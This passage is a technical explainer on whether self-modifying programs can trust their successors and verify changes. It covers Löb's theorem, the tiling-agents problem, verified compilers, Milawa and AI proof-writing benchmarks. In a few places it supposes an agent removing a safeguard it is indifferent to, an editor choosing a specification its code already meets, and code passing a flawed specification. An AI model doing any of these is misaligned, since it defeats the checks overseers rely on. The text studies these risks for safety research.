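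They also claim to prove that a program of their general type can reach any source code by rewriting itself, and they infer that no safety rule inside the code is guaranteed to survive. Taken literally, the theorem is false. Each program has exactly one successor, so a program that always outputs its own code unchanged never reaches any other code. Their proof avoids this case by substituting an editor that works through every possibility and a judge that accepts everything. The proof does support the narrower conclusion that storing a safety rule in rewritable code does not by itself protect the rule.

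## Can a program trust a successor that reasons as it does?

A Gödel machine may have to justify switching to a successor that will find its own proofs. Suppose both versions use the same fixed axioms and rules of proof. The old version can check any particular proof its successor finds and accept the result, but it usually cannot prove in advance that everything the successor proves will be true.

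### Löb's theorem

A *formal theory* has a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving statements from other statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which has the usual axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers. Proofs are texts, and numbers can encode texts, so PA can express statements about its own proofs. Let T be PA or any extension of it whose axioms a program can list, and write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". Three facts hold:

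- (a) If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because it can check the proof.
- (b) T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
- (c) T proves that if □φ, then □□φ.

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved that T can prove □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true") only when T can prove φ itself.

The proof uses a sentence L that means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Such a sentence exists for the same reason that a program can print its own source code. T proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ. The proof assumes that T also proves □φ → φ.

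1. T proves L → (□L → φ), by the definition of L.
2. T proves □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. T proves □L → □□L, by (c).
4. T proves □L → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. T proves □L → φ, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. T proves L, because line 5 is what L means.
7. T proves □L, from line 6 by (a).
8. T proves φ, from lines 5 and 7.

Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency follows if φ is the false statement 0 = 1. T's consistency amounts to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so if T proved that statement, it would also prove 0 = 1.

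Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes DupocBot(k), a program that reads another program's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within a length limit set by k, that the other will cooperate. Against a copy of itself, a short enough proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists if k is large enough. The difficulty for a self-modifying program is that proving its successor safe does not cause the successor to be safe.

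### The Löbian obstacle

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that can replace itself with a new version but must never overwrite a certain file. Safe(v) means that neither version v nor any later version descended from it ever overwrites the file. The current version installs v only if the theory T proves Safe(v), and v will use the same rule for its own successors.

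To prove Safe(v), the current version has to consider every version w that v might install. The obvious argument fails:

1. According to its code, v installs w only if T proves Safe(w).
2. The current version therefore needs the general principle that, for every w, □Safe(w) → Safe(w).
3. Let D be a version that overwrites the file in its first step. The principle covers D, so T must prove □Safe(D) → Safe(D).
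4. By Löb's theorem, T proves Safe(D).
5. The same argument works for every other version, so T proves that they are all safe.

T can also prove that D overwrites the file, by working through D's first step. A theory that proves this general principle is therefore inconsistent.

The current version can prove that D is unsafe, but it cannot prove that v will never find a proof that D is safe, because ruling out such a proof would amount to proving that T is consistent.

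In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced their paper, describes agents as "tiling" if their decision systems approve the construction of very similar agents, creating a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that every judge is wrong about some candidate. The obstacle here is different. In the operating system, v and all its successors may be safe and T may be consistent, but the current version lacks a proof.

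### Keeping the replacement mechanism fixed

The problem largely disappears if the program cannot change the code that approves new versions. Fallenstein and Kumar describe a simple rule. A new version must come with a proof that it is safe until it invokes the replacement mechanism, and it must keep that mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged. The designers then have to establish just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that what the program's theory proves is true. They can use a stronger theory for this, and the program never has to prove that its own theory is sound.

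The protected mechanism therefore provides the guarantee, but it also prevents the program from adopting a better proof checker unless the rule allows some changes. The Milawa prover, for instance, accepts a new checker after a proof that the new checker can prove only statements the old one could also prove.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests a similar restriction for two agents, in which the second may think but not act. The first agent then only has to approve particular conclusions, which is easier than giving general permission to act. For a self-modifying program, this could mean limiting which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

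### A ladder of weaker theories

A program that can change its replacement mechanism could give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA. T₁ adds to T₀ every statement of the form "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", T₂ does the same for T₁, and so on up to T₁₀.

A version that uses T₁₀ can approve one that uses T₉, because T₁₀ proves that whatever T₉ proves is true. The second version can approve a third that uses T₈. After ten handovers, the program uses T₀. It can still install a successor whose behaviour it can analyse directly, but it cannot give a successor general permission to act on whatever that successor proves in T₀.

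Adding levels only delays this. With a million levels, a program that replaced itself every second would run out in less than twelve days. A theory that combines all the finite levels does not help either, because a version with this theory can approve a successor at any finite level but has to choose one, and later successors can only move down from there.

ZFC, the standard theory of sets, has infinitely many axioms, and for each finite selection of them it can prove that the selection is consistent. A program that uses ZFC could therefore trust a successor that uses a large finite selection, at least for claims like "never overwrites the file". That successor could in turn trust only a successor that uses a weaker selection.

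### Chains that never end

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an infinite series of agents, each of which can justify activating the next. No agent's deductive power falls below a level the designer chooses at the start.

In 2013, Benja Fallenstein described a series of theories that shows how this is possible. In one such series, theory Vₙ is PA plus the axiom "If no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Vₙ₊₁ is consistent."

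For any particular n, PA can check all the numbers up to n. If ZFC is consistent, none of them encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so Vₙ proves that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent. The chain is infinite, and every theory in it includes PA. But each version's trust in the next depends on the consistency of ZFC, which none of these theories can prove.

Consistency is enough to make Vₙ₊₁'s proof of a claim such as "version w never overwrites the file" reliable. If w did overwrite the file at step 1,000, Vₙ₊₁ could prove this by running w for 1,000 steps. Vₙ₊₁ would then be inconsistent if it had also proved that w never overwrites the file.

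A program with a consistent theory can still fail at a goal that requires something to happen eventually. Suppose the operating system must make one backup but may do it on any day. If its theory lets it trust its successor completely, Monday's version can argue that Tuesday's version will act only on a proof that a backup will happen. Monday's version trusts that proof, so it concludes that a backup will happen and that it does not need to make one. Tuesday's version uses the same argument to leave the backup to Wednesday's version, and so on, so no version ever makes it. Yudkowsky called this the *procrastination paradox*. Every version has proved a false statement, so the theory is unsound even if it is consistent.

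The finite ladder avoids the paradox because the last version has no successor to rely on. An infinite sequence needs another way to make a version act.

### Counting down without knowing the number

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *parametric polymorphism*, every version uses the same theory, which is Peano arithmetic with an extra symbol, κ, that stands for an unspecified whole number. Its added axioms have the form "if κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)". A version therefore trusts its successor's conclusions only after replacing κ with κ − 1 in them.

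Let Safe(κ, v) mean that v and its successors behave safely for κ updates. The current version can prove this for a successor v that uses the same theory and approval rule:

- If κ is 0, it only has to show that v is safe until v replaces itself, which it can do by analysing v's code.
- If κ is greater than 0, v installs w only after proving Safe(κ, w). The current version can infer Safe(κ − 1, w). One update to w plus κ − 1 safe updates after it makes κ in all.

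The successor can repeat this argument because it uses the same theory. The approach also prevents procrastination. Suppose the backup must happen within κ days. A version that leaves the backup to its successor cannot prove that the goal will be met, because κ might be 0.

We can show from outside the theory that everything it proves about κ is true whatever number κ stands for, so the versions stay safe through any number of updates. But a version reasoning within the theory cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0, so it cannot use this argument to prove that the next ten updates will be safe.

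A commenter on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* argued that each version can approve another because no version ever determines anything about κ. The chain therefore doesn't have to stop at a version that finds κ too small.

### Putting it into a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a related method in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They described HOL inside HOL and built a mathematical model in which the inner version's statements mean the same as the outer version's. If the inner version proves φ, then φ is true in the model, so the outer version can conclude φ.

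This approach requires a stronger assumption in the outer logic, that a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite size so large that taking unions and power sets of smaller sets never reaches it. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that one exists. The inner logic cannot use the outer logic's assumption. If the inner logic assumes n of these cardinals, the outer logic has to assume n + 1, which again puts it one level higher on the ladder.

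To repeat the step for every new version, Fallenstein and Kumar replaced the fixed n with a variable t. A proposed version v needs a proof that, for every t, v is safe for t updates if t nested cardinals exist. The current version can then conclude that v is safe for t updates if t + 1 nested cardinals exist. It needs the extra cardinal to trust the proof, but installing v is itself an update, so the number of updates also rises to t + 1. Because the two numbers still match, v can use the same principle to approve its own successors.

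The argument still assumes at the start that there are enough cardinals for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar can obtain a suitable model by adding to ZFC the much stronger assumption that there is a Mahlo cardinal. That is a lot to assume in order to show that a program will not overwrite a file, though they point out that such assumptions are not uncommon in set theory.

The software consists of about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. It proves the principles for reasoning about successors but does not include a self-replacing operating system, which the authors left for future work. Fallenstein was employed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the implementation ran into difficulties that earlier theory had not revealed. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism,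 which lets one statement cover many types of object.

### Giving up certainty

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a property of provability that probabilities lack. If a theory proves φ → ψ and φ, it also proves ψ. But a program that gives φ → ψ and φ a probability of 90% each may give ψ only 80%. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason in probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would trust their successors.

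In the same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system of probabilities can describe itself almost exactly. They proved that there is a consistent way to assign a probability P(φ) to every statement so that, for all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The system is therefore certain of any range that strictly contains one of its own probabilities. Consider the sentence λ, "the probability of this sentence is less than 1/2":

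- If P(λ) were below 1/2, the system would be certain of that. It would then be certain of λ, so P(λ) would be 1.
- If P(λ) were above 1/2, it would be certain that λ is false, so P(λ) would be 0.

P(λ) must therefore be exactly 1/2. The system assigns probability 1 to P(λ) being within a millionth of 1/2, or within any other margin, but only probability 1/2 to P(λ) being below 1/2.

No program can compute all these probabilities, even approximately. Such a program could also separate the statements that Peano arithmetic proves from those it disproves, which is impossible. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* calls the method a partial way around the obstacle. The paper instead aims for approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps, which doesn't cover what the successor does after them.

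Logical inductors, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, are computable processes that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. They revise these probabilities day by day so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from their mistakes while risking only a limited amount. They also trust their future beliefs. Roughly, if a logical inductor conditions on later giving a statement a probability of at least 90%, its present probability for that statement is also at least about 90%. But this holds only in the long run, and the theorem does not give a date by which a particular belief becomes reliable. The theorem also concerns only beliefs, so it does not show that a program would be right to let its successor act.

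*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers a program that estimates quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. Such a program would trust itself if learning that a good argument exists changed its estimate as much as seeing the argument would. The paper describes this as plausible, and Löb's theorem does not seem to rule it out, but in 2022 nobody knew how to build such a program.

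*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) avoids Löb's theorem by weakening what agents know about their own knowledge. Its agents have strong evidence for their beliefs but do not always know whether they know something, so a step in Löb's proof can fail. This makes them more like people, but a program that counts something as known exactly when PA proves it cannot use this approach, because facts (a) to (c) hold for it whatever its designer intends.

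### Choosing not to change

Demski and colleagues define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. They study *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent makes the choice it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in.

In one form of this theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, a table that gives an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that the agent's success depends only on what it does, not on how it decides. Under this assumption, any policy that includes self-modification has an equally good alternative that produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

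The agent may still be indifferent. If a safeguard makes no difference to its utility, the theorem does not rule out removing it.

Another reason Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the result is that an agent that plans everything in one calculation has no later decisions left to trust. They endorse what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the *Vingean principle*, that a theory of trust must allow for a successor whose decisions its predecessor cannot predict.

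In a second form of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and it forgets the first choice before making the second. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it will press red the other time, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green only $2. It may therefore press red twice, and it would do better to modify itself to choose a complete policy.

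Demski and colleagues can rule out self-modification here only by assuming that no such coordination problem arises. This amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then sketch a version with weaker assumptions, in which each modification may change only one of the agent's responses.

### Theories that grow

The ladder weakens the theory at each handover. Turing in 1939 and Solomon Feferman in 1962 studied the opposite process, strengthening a theory by repeatedly adding statements about its own reliability. In the simplest version, C₀ is PA, C₁ adds the statement that C₀ is consistent, C₂ adds the statement that C₁ is consistent, and so on. Each theory can prove something that the previous one could not. C_ω combines all the finite levels, and C_ω+1 adds the statement that C_ω is consistent.

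C₀ cannot prove that C₁ is consistent, so a program that approves only what it can prove reliable would not adopt C₁. Its designer has to supply the rule that adds these consistency statements. The rule is safe if the starting theory is sound, but consistency alone is not enough. For example, the theory "PA, plus the statement that PA is inconsistent" is consistent if PA is. Adding the statement that this theory is consistent produces a contradiction, because that statement implies that PA is consistent.

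Fallenstein and Kumar explain that, in a technical sense, such sequences prove every true statement of arithmetic. To get this result, Feferman had to add principles stronger than consistency. Turing's method for simpler statements shows the problem with treating this as a way past Gödel's theorem.

Building a theory C that combines infinitely many levels requires a program that lists the levels to include. Suppose the program tests even numbers in order and adds the next finite level for each one that satisfies Goldbach's conjecture. If it finds a counterexample, it instead adds the statement that C itself is consistent. We define C⁺ as C plus the statement that C is consistent.

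C⁺ proves Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture were false, C would contain the statement of its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. But C⁺ has an axiom that C is consistent, so the conjecture must be true.

This gives no evidence about whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, C⁺ is inconsistent and proves everything, including the conjecture. If it is true, C⁺ is one description of C_ω+1. We would already have to know that the conjecture is true to know that C⁺ describes C_ω+1.

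Choosing how far to continue is not mechanical, because no program can tell in every case which descriptions list genuine levels. A designer can fix a rule that generates only descriptions known to be genuine, but a program can then list everything the resulting theories prove. Together, these theories form one theory of the ordinary kind, and if it is sound, it cannot prove its own consistency. So even if the program keeps adding axioms forever, the fixed rule limits what it will ever prove.

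### Do real systems need this kind of trust?

In the online discussion *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, a critic proposed requiring a proof of safety for every change. This would block some safe changes that can't be proven safe, but the critic did not find that very restrictive. The reply was that MIRI's work starts from exactly this strategy and that blocking those changes is not the problem. The difficulty arises when a change affects the part of the program that will approve later changes.

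A deeper objection is that a limit on proof may not matter, because people build AI systems without proving them safe. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed MIRI's research in 2016. Its technical advisers strongly agreed that this kind of work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. The reviewers found most of the papers unimpressive, though not Fallenstein and Kumar's. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its assessment.

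The argument for proof is that small risks add up. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of destroying a safeguard, the safeguard has a 37% chance of surviving a million changes. MIRI's *New report* (2015) argues that because an agent able to improve itself might far surpass human intelligence, it is vital that the result serves human interests.

But this is an argument for very reliable judgement, which need not come from a program's proof about its own theory. The risk budget of Wu and colleagues, for instance, uses statistical tests to limit the total chance of a bad change, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle to it.

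The obstacle therefore applies mainly to programs that approve successors by proof, let those successors change the approval mechanism, and expect them to keep an equally strong theory. Today's coding agents are not programs of this kind, since they mostly rely on tests. Demski and colleagues hope that results about trust will eventually help people decide when to rely on an AI system, but acknowledge that these theorems "have a long way to go" before they yield significant practical advice.

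## What can be proved about code that changes while it runs?

Löb's theorem limits a program's ability to trust whatever its successor will later prove. Proving that one particular piece of code is correct is easier. For example, the sorter's first rewrite stops each pass through the list one place earlier than the previous pass. The judge accepted this rewrite after testing it on lists of up to ten items, but those tests didn't establish whether it works on longer lists.

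A single proof can cover lists of every length. It uses the condition that, after p walks, the p largest items are at the end of the list, in order, and the list still contains the same items as at the start. This condition holds trivially before the first walk, when p is 0. If it holds after p walks, the next walk carries the largest remaining item to the place just before those p, so it also holds after p + 1. After n − 1 walks, the one remaining item is at the front and is no larger than the others, so the list is in order.

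The computer scientist Tony Hoare turned this kind of reasoning into a formal system in 1969. In his notation,

{p} c {q}

means that if condition p holds before the code c runs, condition q holds when it finishes. To verify a long program, we prove such a statement for each step and check that the condition after one step supplies the condition the next step needs.

### Treating code as part of the state

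In Hoare's system, p and q describe the data, while c is a fixed text. Here is a program for which that fails. It adds up a list by changing its own instruction, as programs for the EDVAC would have done:

```
place 5: add the number in place 100 to the total
place 6: raise the address in place 5 by one
place 7: go back to place 5 unless n rounds are complete
```

Suppose the total starts at 0 and the list, stored from place 100 onwards, is 7, 2, 5. The program gets 14. Someone who treated the code as constant in a proof would conclude that the program gets 21, because they would assume that every round adds the 7 in place 100.

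In 2007, Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg dropped the assumption that code is constant. In their system, instructions are ordinary contents of memory, so conditions can describe them like any other data. For the adding program, the condition after k rounds would be:

- The total is the sum of the first k numbers.
- Place 5 contains "add the number in place 100 + k to the total".
- Places 6 and 7 contain their original instructions.

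If this condition holds for k, then after one more round it holds for k + 1, and after n rounds the total is the sum of the list. The proof is no harder than the one for the sorter, but it requires keeping track of the code.

In a large program, that could mean keeping track of everything, since any instruction might overwrite any other. Cai and his colleagues avoided this with *separation logic*, in which p ∗ r means that memory divides into two non-overlapping parts, one satisfying p and the other r. Under its *frame rule*, if {p} c {q} holds, then so does {p ∗ r} c {q ∗ r}. A proof about the three instructions above therefore remains valid whatever the rest of memory contains, including other code.

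The three researchers had in mind software such as boot loaders, which copy an operating system into memory as data and then jump into it. They proved their method sound in the proof assistant Coq and used the method to verify programs that run on ordinary x86 processors or on a simulator. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* later presented an analyser, also proved correct in Coq, that automatically extracted memory-safety properties from several of the three researchers' test programs.

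### A compiler that writes machine code as it runs

A *just-in-time compiler* translates a program into machine code while the program is running, then runs that code. In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Myreen (2010) gave what he believed was the first proof that such a compiler is correct.

His compiler accepts programs in a small language with eight instructions that work on a stack of numbers. This one finds the greatest common divisor of the top two:

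```
0: jeq 6     if the top two are equal, go to 6
1: jlt 4     if the top one is smaller, go to 4
2: sub       subtract the second from the top one
3: jump 0
4: swap      exchange the top two
5: jump 0
6: stop
```

If the stack starts with 12 on top of 8, it becomes 4 and 8, then 8 and 4, then 4 and 4, so the answer is 4. The compiler always translates an instruction the same way, so `swap` always becomes the two bytes 87 07. Jumps take more care because the translated instructions have different lengths, and the compiler has to calculate where each one starts.

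The proof relies on an invariant that links the stack program to the machine. The invariant requires that the right numbers are in the right places, a correct translation of the whole program is in memory, and the processor is at the instruction that corresponds to the current step. Myreen proved that the code generator establishes this invariant and that every step of the stack program preserves it. The result covers every program in the language that runs to completion.

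Real processors may fetch instructions from a cache, a fast copy of part of memory that can be out of date. After a program overwrites an instruction, the processor might therefore still run the old version. Myreen's model of the processor includes this cache. In his logic, code is data that is safe to execute because the cache agrees with memory. Certain jumps update the cache and so turn data into code.

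A second version of the compiler translates each instruction only when the program first needs it. The generated code can call the code generator, which may alter the code that called it. For this version, the invariant also requires that the generator is still present and that its record of what it has translated is accurate.

The fixed translation rules make the guarantee possible but limit speed. The compiler cannot adopt a faster way to translate `swap`, however often it runs. Later work has aimed at more practical compilers. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie, 2023) reuses the proofs of CompCert, a verified compiler for C. *Icarus* (Smith, Sharma and colleagues) presents a framework that automatically verifies the safety of just-in-time compilers for web browsers, where one bug can defeat all of the language's protections.

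### Code that arrives with its proof

Myreen verified the code generator, so nobody has to check what it generates. When nobody has verified the editor that produces the code, the editor can supply a proof with each piece of code. Necula and Lee called this *proof-carrying code* in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996).

Their setting was the kernel of an operating system, which must sometimes run code from an untrusted source. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy, for example that the code may read and write only certain parts of memory. Whoever supplies the code attaches a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel computes from the code what the proof must establish, then checks the proof. This method needs neither cryptography nor a trusted third party. If someone tampers with the code in transit, the kernel rejects it unless the proof is still valid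 for the altered code, in which case that code also obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee tested proof-carrying code on packet filters, small routines that examine each incoming network packet for an application. Existing methods for running filters safely included interpreting them in the kernel, as the Berkeley Packet Filter did, inserting extra checks into their code (Software Fault Isolation), and writing them in a safe language such as Modula-3. Proof-carrying code let Necula and Lee write filters in hand-tuned assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran with no further safety checks. These filters were faster than those built by any of the other three methods.

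The sorter's judge could likewise accept new code only with a proof that the code sorts lists of every length. This would stop the series of rewrites that use insertion sort on short lists but return long ones unchanged, because no valid proof exists for any of them.

### A proof checker that replaces itself

Proof-carrying code uses a fixed checker, but the theorem prover Milawa can replace its checker with a more capable one. Jared Davis built Milawa for his 2009 dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, *A self-verifying theorem prover*. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how Milawa works and proves that it never accepts a false statement.

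Milawa starts with a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp. About 800 of them form the first proof checker, Level 1, which accepts only the most basic steps. Suppose a proof has established "A or B" and needs "B or A". Level 1 requires two further steps:

1. "Not A, or A", which is always true.
2. "B or A", by a rule that combines "A or B" with "not A, or A" and cancels A against "not A".

The Level 2 checker accepts the whole move as one step, and does the same for 25 similar shortcuts. Each saves only a few steps, but a long proof uses them constantly.

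The kernel has a command called `switch` that installs a new checker. Before it will do so, the user must prove a *fidelity claim*:

for every x, if the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ, then there is some p that Level 1 accepts as a proof of φ.

The current checker verifies the proof of this claim. The kernel switches checkers between commands, so it never has to replace one in the middle of a proof.

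Davis took Milawa through ten such switches, to Level 11. The later levels add rules for equality, splitting a problem into cases, and rewriting expressions into simpler ones. Level 11 can apply whole sequences of these methods as a single proof step, so it is a theorem prover.

Davis and Myreen compared the levels on one moderately difficult proof. It shows that Milawa's procedure for evaluating expressions is correct, for example when it replaces "factorial of 5" with 120. Size is in millions of *conses*, the pairs from which Lisp builds its data. These are some of the levels:

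| Level | Main addition | Time to build proof (s) | Size (million conses) | Time to check proof (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Basic logical rules | 6,238 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 2,879 | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 768 | 222 | 1,874 |
| 9 | Simple rewriting | 167 | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Rewriting with conditions | 65 | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 8 | 27 | 163 |

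Checking the proof took almost nine hours at Level 2 and under three minutes at Level 11, about 190 times faster. At Level 1, building the proof failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The gains vary from proof to proof, and a new level does not always help. Level 10 took slightly longer than Level 9 to check this proof, even though its version of the proof was less than half the size.

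### Faster, but with the same theorems

Level 11 can finish proofs that are impractical at Level 1, but every formula it accepts could in principle be proved at Level 1. Suppose Level 2 accepts a proof of the fidelity claim for Level 3. Level 2's fidelity claim guarantees that a Level 1 proof of that claim exists, even if it is too long for anybody to write out. If Level 1 is sound, the claim about Level 3 is therefore true, and everything Level 3 accepts also has a Level 1 proof. The same argument applies at each level up to Level 11. It is enough to know that the Level 1 proof exists; nobody has to produce it, as Moore emphasises in his summary of Davis's work in *Milawa*.

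Löb's theorem is no obstacle here, because the fidelity claim is only that Level 1 could have proved anything the new checker proves, not that those results are true. People outside the system must judge whether Level 1 itself is sound.

The fidelity claim prevents Milawa from ever adopting stronger axioms. Suppose a user proposed a checker that also accepts the statement that Milawa's logic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, Level 1 cannot prove that statement if the logic is consistent, so the fidelity claim for this checker would be false and the kernel would reject the checker. Requiring the claim keeps Milawa sound through any number of switches and permanently fixes which theorems it can prove, though a new checker can still let it prove them faster.

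The claim does not require the new checker to be better than the old one. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker which rejects everything would be "perfectly safe, though not useful". If a user installed one, the kernel would reject every new proof, including any needed to switch checkers again.

Milawa's checker improves recursively, since each level makes it practical to verify the next. Proving Level 2's fidelity claim took 4,188 theorems and 1.7 gigabytes of proofs, and the team had worried that even this might be impractical. A proof directly from Level 2 to all of Milawa's methods would still have been too large, so Davis had to add intermediate levels.

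But Davis designed the changes himself. He measured which methods made proofs long, chose the rules for each level, and worked out the argument for each level in ACL2, an older theorem prover, before redoing it in Milawa. Davis explains on the Milawa website that the finished prover found the proofs for the earlier switches and wrote them in a form the first checker could read.

### What lies under the first checker

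The whole chain depends on Level 1. Davis and Myreen used HOL4, the prover that Fallenstein and Kumar also used, to show that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel's source code follows it. The kernel runs on a Lisp system, which must compile each new checker, itself a Lisp function, while it is running. Ordinary Lisp systems are far larger than Milawa's kernel, so Davis and Myreen wrote their own, Jitawa, with a verified just-in-time compiler and about 8,200 machine instructions in all. Working through all the levels on Jitawa takes five days, about eight times as long as on a standard Lisp system. The whole project took around four person-years.

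The proof uncovered two minor bugs in the kernel. One was an omission from a table, and the other let the kernel accept definitions with malformed parameter lists. Davis and Myreen did not see how either could lead to a false theorem. Still, many careful readers had missed both bugs, even though the program was written to be obviously correct.

*Self-compilation and self-verification* (Kumar, 2016) applied a similar approach to CakeML, a programming language whose verified compiler can compile itself, and used it as the base for a verified kernel for higher-order logic.

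### What the guarantee leaves out

Davis and Myreen list what a determined sceptic could still doubt. HOL4 might contain a bug that their proof relies on. Their model of the x86 processor might be wrong, or a particular chip might be faulty. Milawa also relies on the operating system to read its input and protect its memory, and on a small unverified program to start it. These are all part of the trusted base, and changing Milawa's checker does not make any of them more reliable.

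The specification could also be wrong. Suppose the sorter's judge requires a proof that the output is always in order, but the programmer forgets to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would then pass, using far fewer comparisons than any correct sorter. Similarly, a packet filter that discards every packet can satisfy a policy about memory.

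Even Milawa's main theorem has a gap of this kind. It allows the program to stop with an error message at any time, because real machines run out of memory, so a version of Jitawa that always stopped at once would satisfy it. Davis and Myreen rule this out by testing rather than proof, running the system through all eleven levels.

The remaining drawback is that the judge rejects safe changes when nobody has found a proof. Sometimes no proof is available, no matter the effort, as with the sorting routine that works only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. More often a proof exists but takes too much work. Davis, for example, could not add a rule to a level if verifying the rule was too complex for the level below.

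### Can machines write the proofs?

Such proofs should take less work if language models can write them. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it meets them. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. The success rate in Dafny on the narrower task of verification alone rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

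Part of the difference between languages comes from how much of the proof the model has to find itself. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms in the same three systems, finds one barrier in Dafny and Verus and another in Lean. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in much of the proof, and the model's main difficulty is writing the hints in the right form. In Lean, the model has to find the steps itself. The three parts of Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark also differ in size, so their success rates are not a controlled comparison of the languages.

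The figures are from September 2025 and concern separate programming problems rather than changes to a large working system. Milawa, by comparison, needed 13,563 theorems for its ten switches. Still, judging by these figures, the effort needed for a proof seems to be falling quickly, at least for small programs with a clear specification.

A success rate well below 100% matters less here than with the statistical tests of Wu and colleagues, where even a failed attempt uses up part of the risk budget. With a sound checker, a thousand failed attempts waste only computing time. But repeated attempts also give the model more chances to pass because of a mistake in the specification, which a proof checker cannot detect. *AlgoVeri* describes verified code generation as producing the specification, the code and the proof. In a self-modifying program, an editor that wrote its own specification could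 choose one that its code already meets, so the specification has to stay outside the editor's control.

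## Which parts of running software are hard to replace?

After a judge accepts a change, the program still has to install it. Milawa's kernel switches checkers between commands, when no proof is partly checked. A telephone exchange or a busy server may always have work in progress, so engineers have developed *live updating*, which replaces parts of a program while it runs. Their experience shows which parts stay fixed in practice and what it takes to make them replaceable.

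### Code in use and data in the old format

Suppose the sorter replaces its solver halfway through a list. The processor tracks its place in a program by memory address, so once the new code has overwritten the old, that address may hold a different instruction, or the middle of one. A function is also still in use while it waits for another function it has called, because the machine has stored a return address that points into the waiting function.

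The existing data may also be incompatible with the new code. Suppose the new solver treats the first number in every list as the list's length. It would read the old list 2, 9, 4 as two items, 9 and 4, then sort those and lose the 2 without any error message.

The sorter can avoid both problems by finishing its current list, converting any lists that are waiting, and then switching. Finding a safe moment is harder in a larger system, where some code is always in use and other programs keep changing the data.

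*A formal framework for on-line software version change* (Gupta, Jalote and Barua, 1996) proves that no procedure can decide in every case whether a live update is valid. The paper defines an update as valid if the updated program is certain to reach, in finite time, a state that the new version could have reached from its own starting point.

Suppose the old version prints the same word forever. The new version first runs some other program, Q, and if Q halts, the new version clears the memory and enters the same printing loop. An update that moves the running program straight into the new version's loop is valid only if Q halts, so an algorithm that could always tell whether an update is valid would solve the halting problem. As with Rice's theorem, this does not rule out a cautious rule that accepts some valid updates and no invalid ones. Gupta and colleagues gave conditions of this kind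 for programs made up of procedures.

### Patching Linux without a restart

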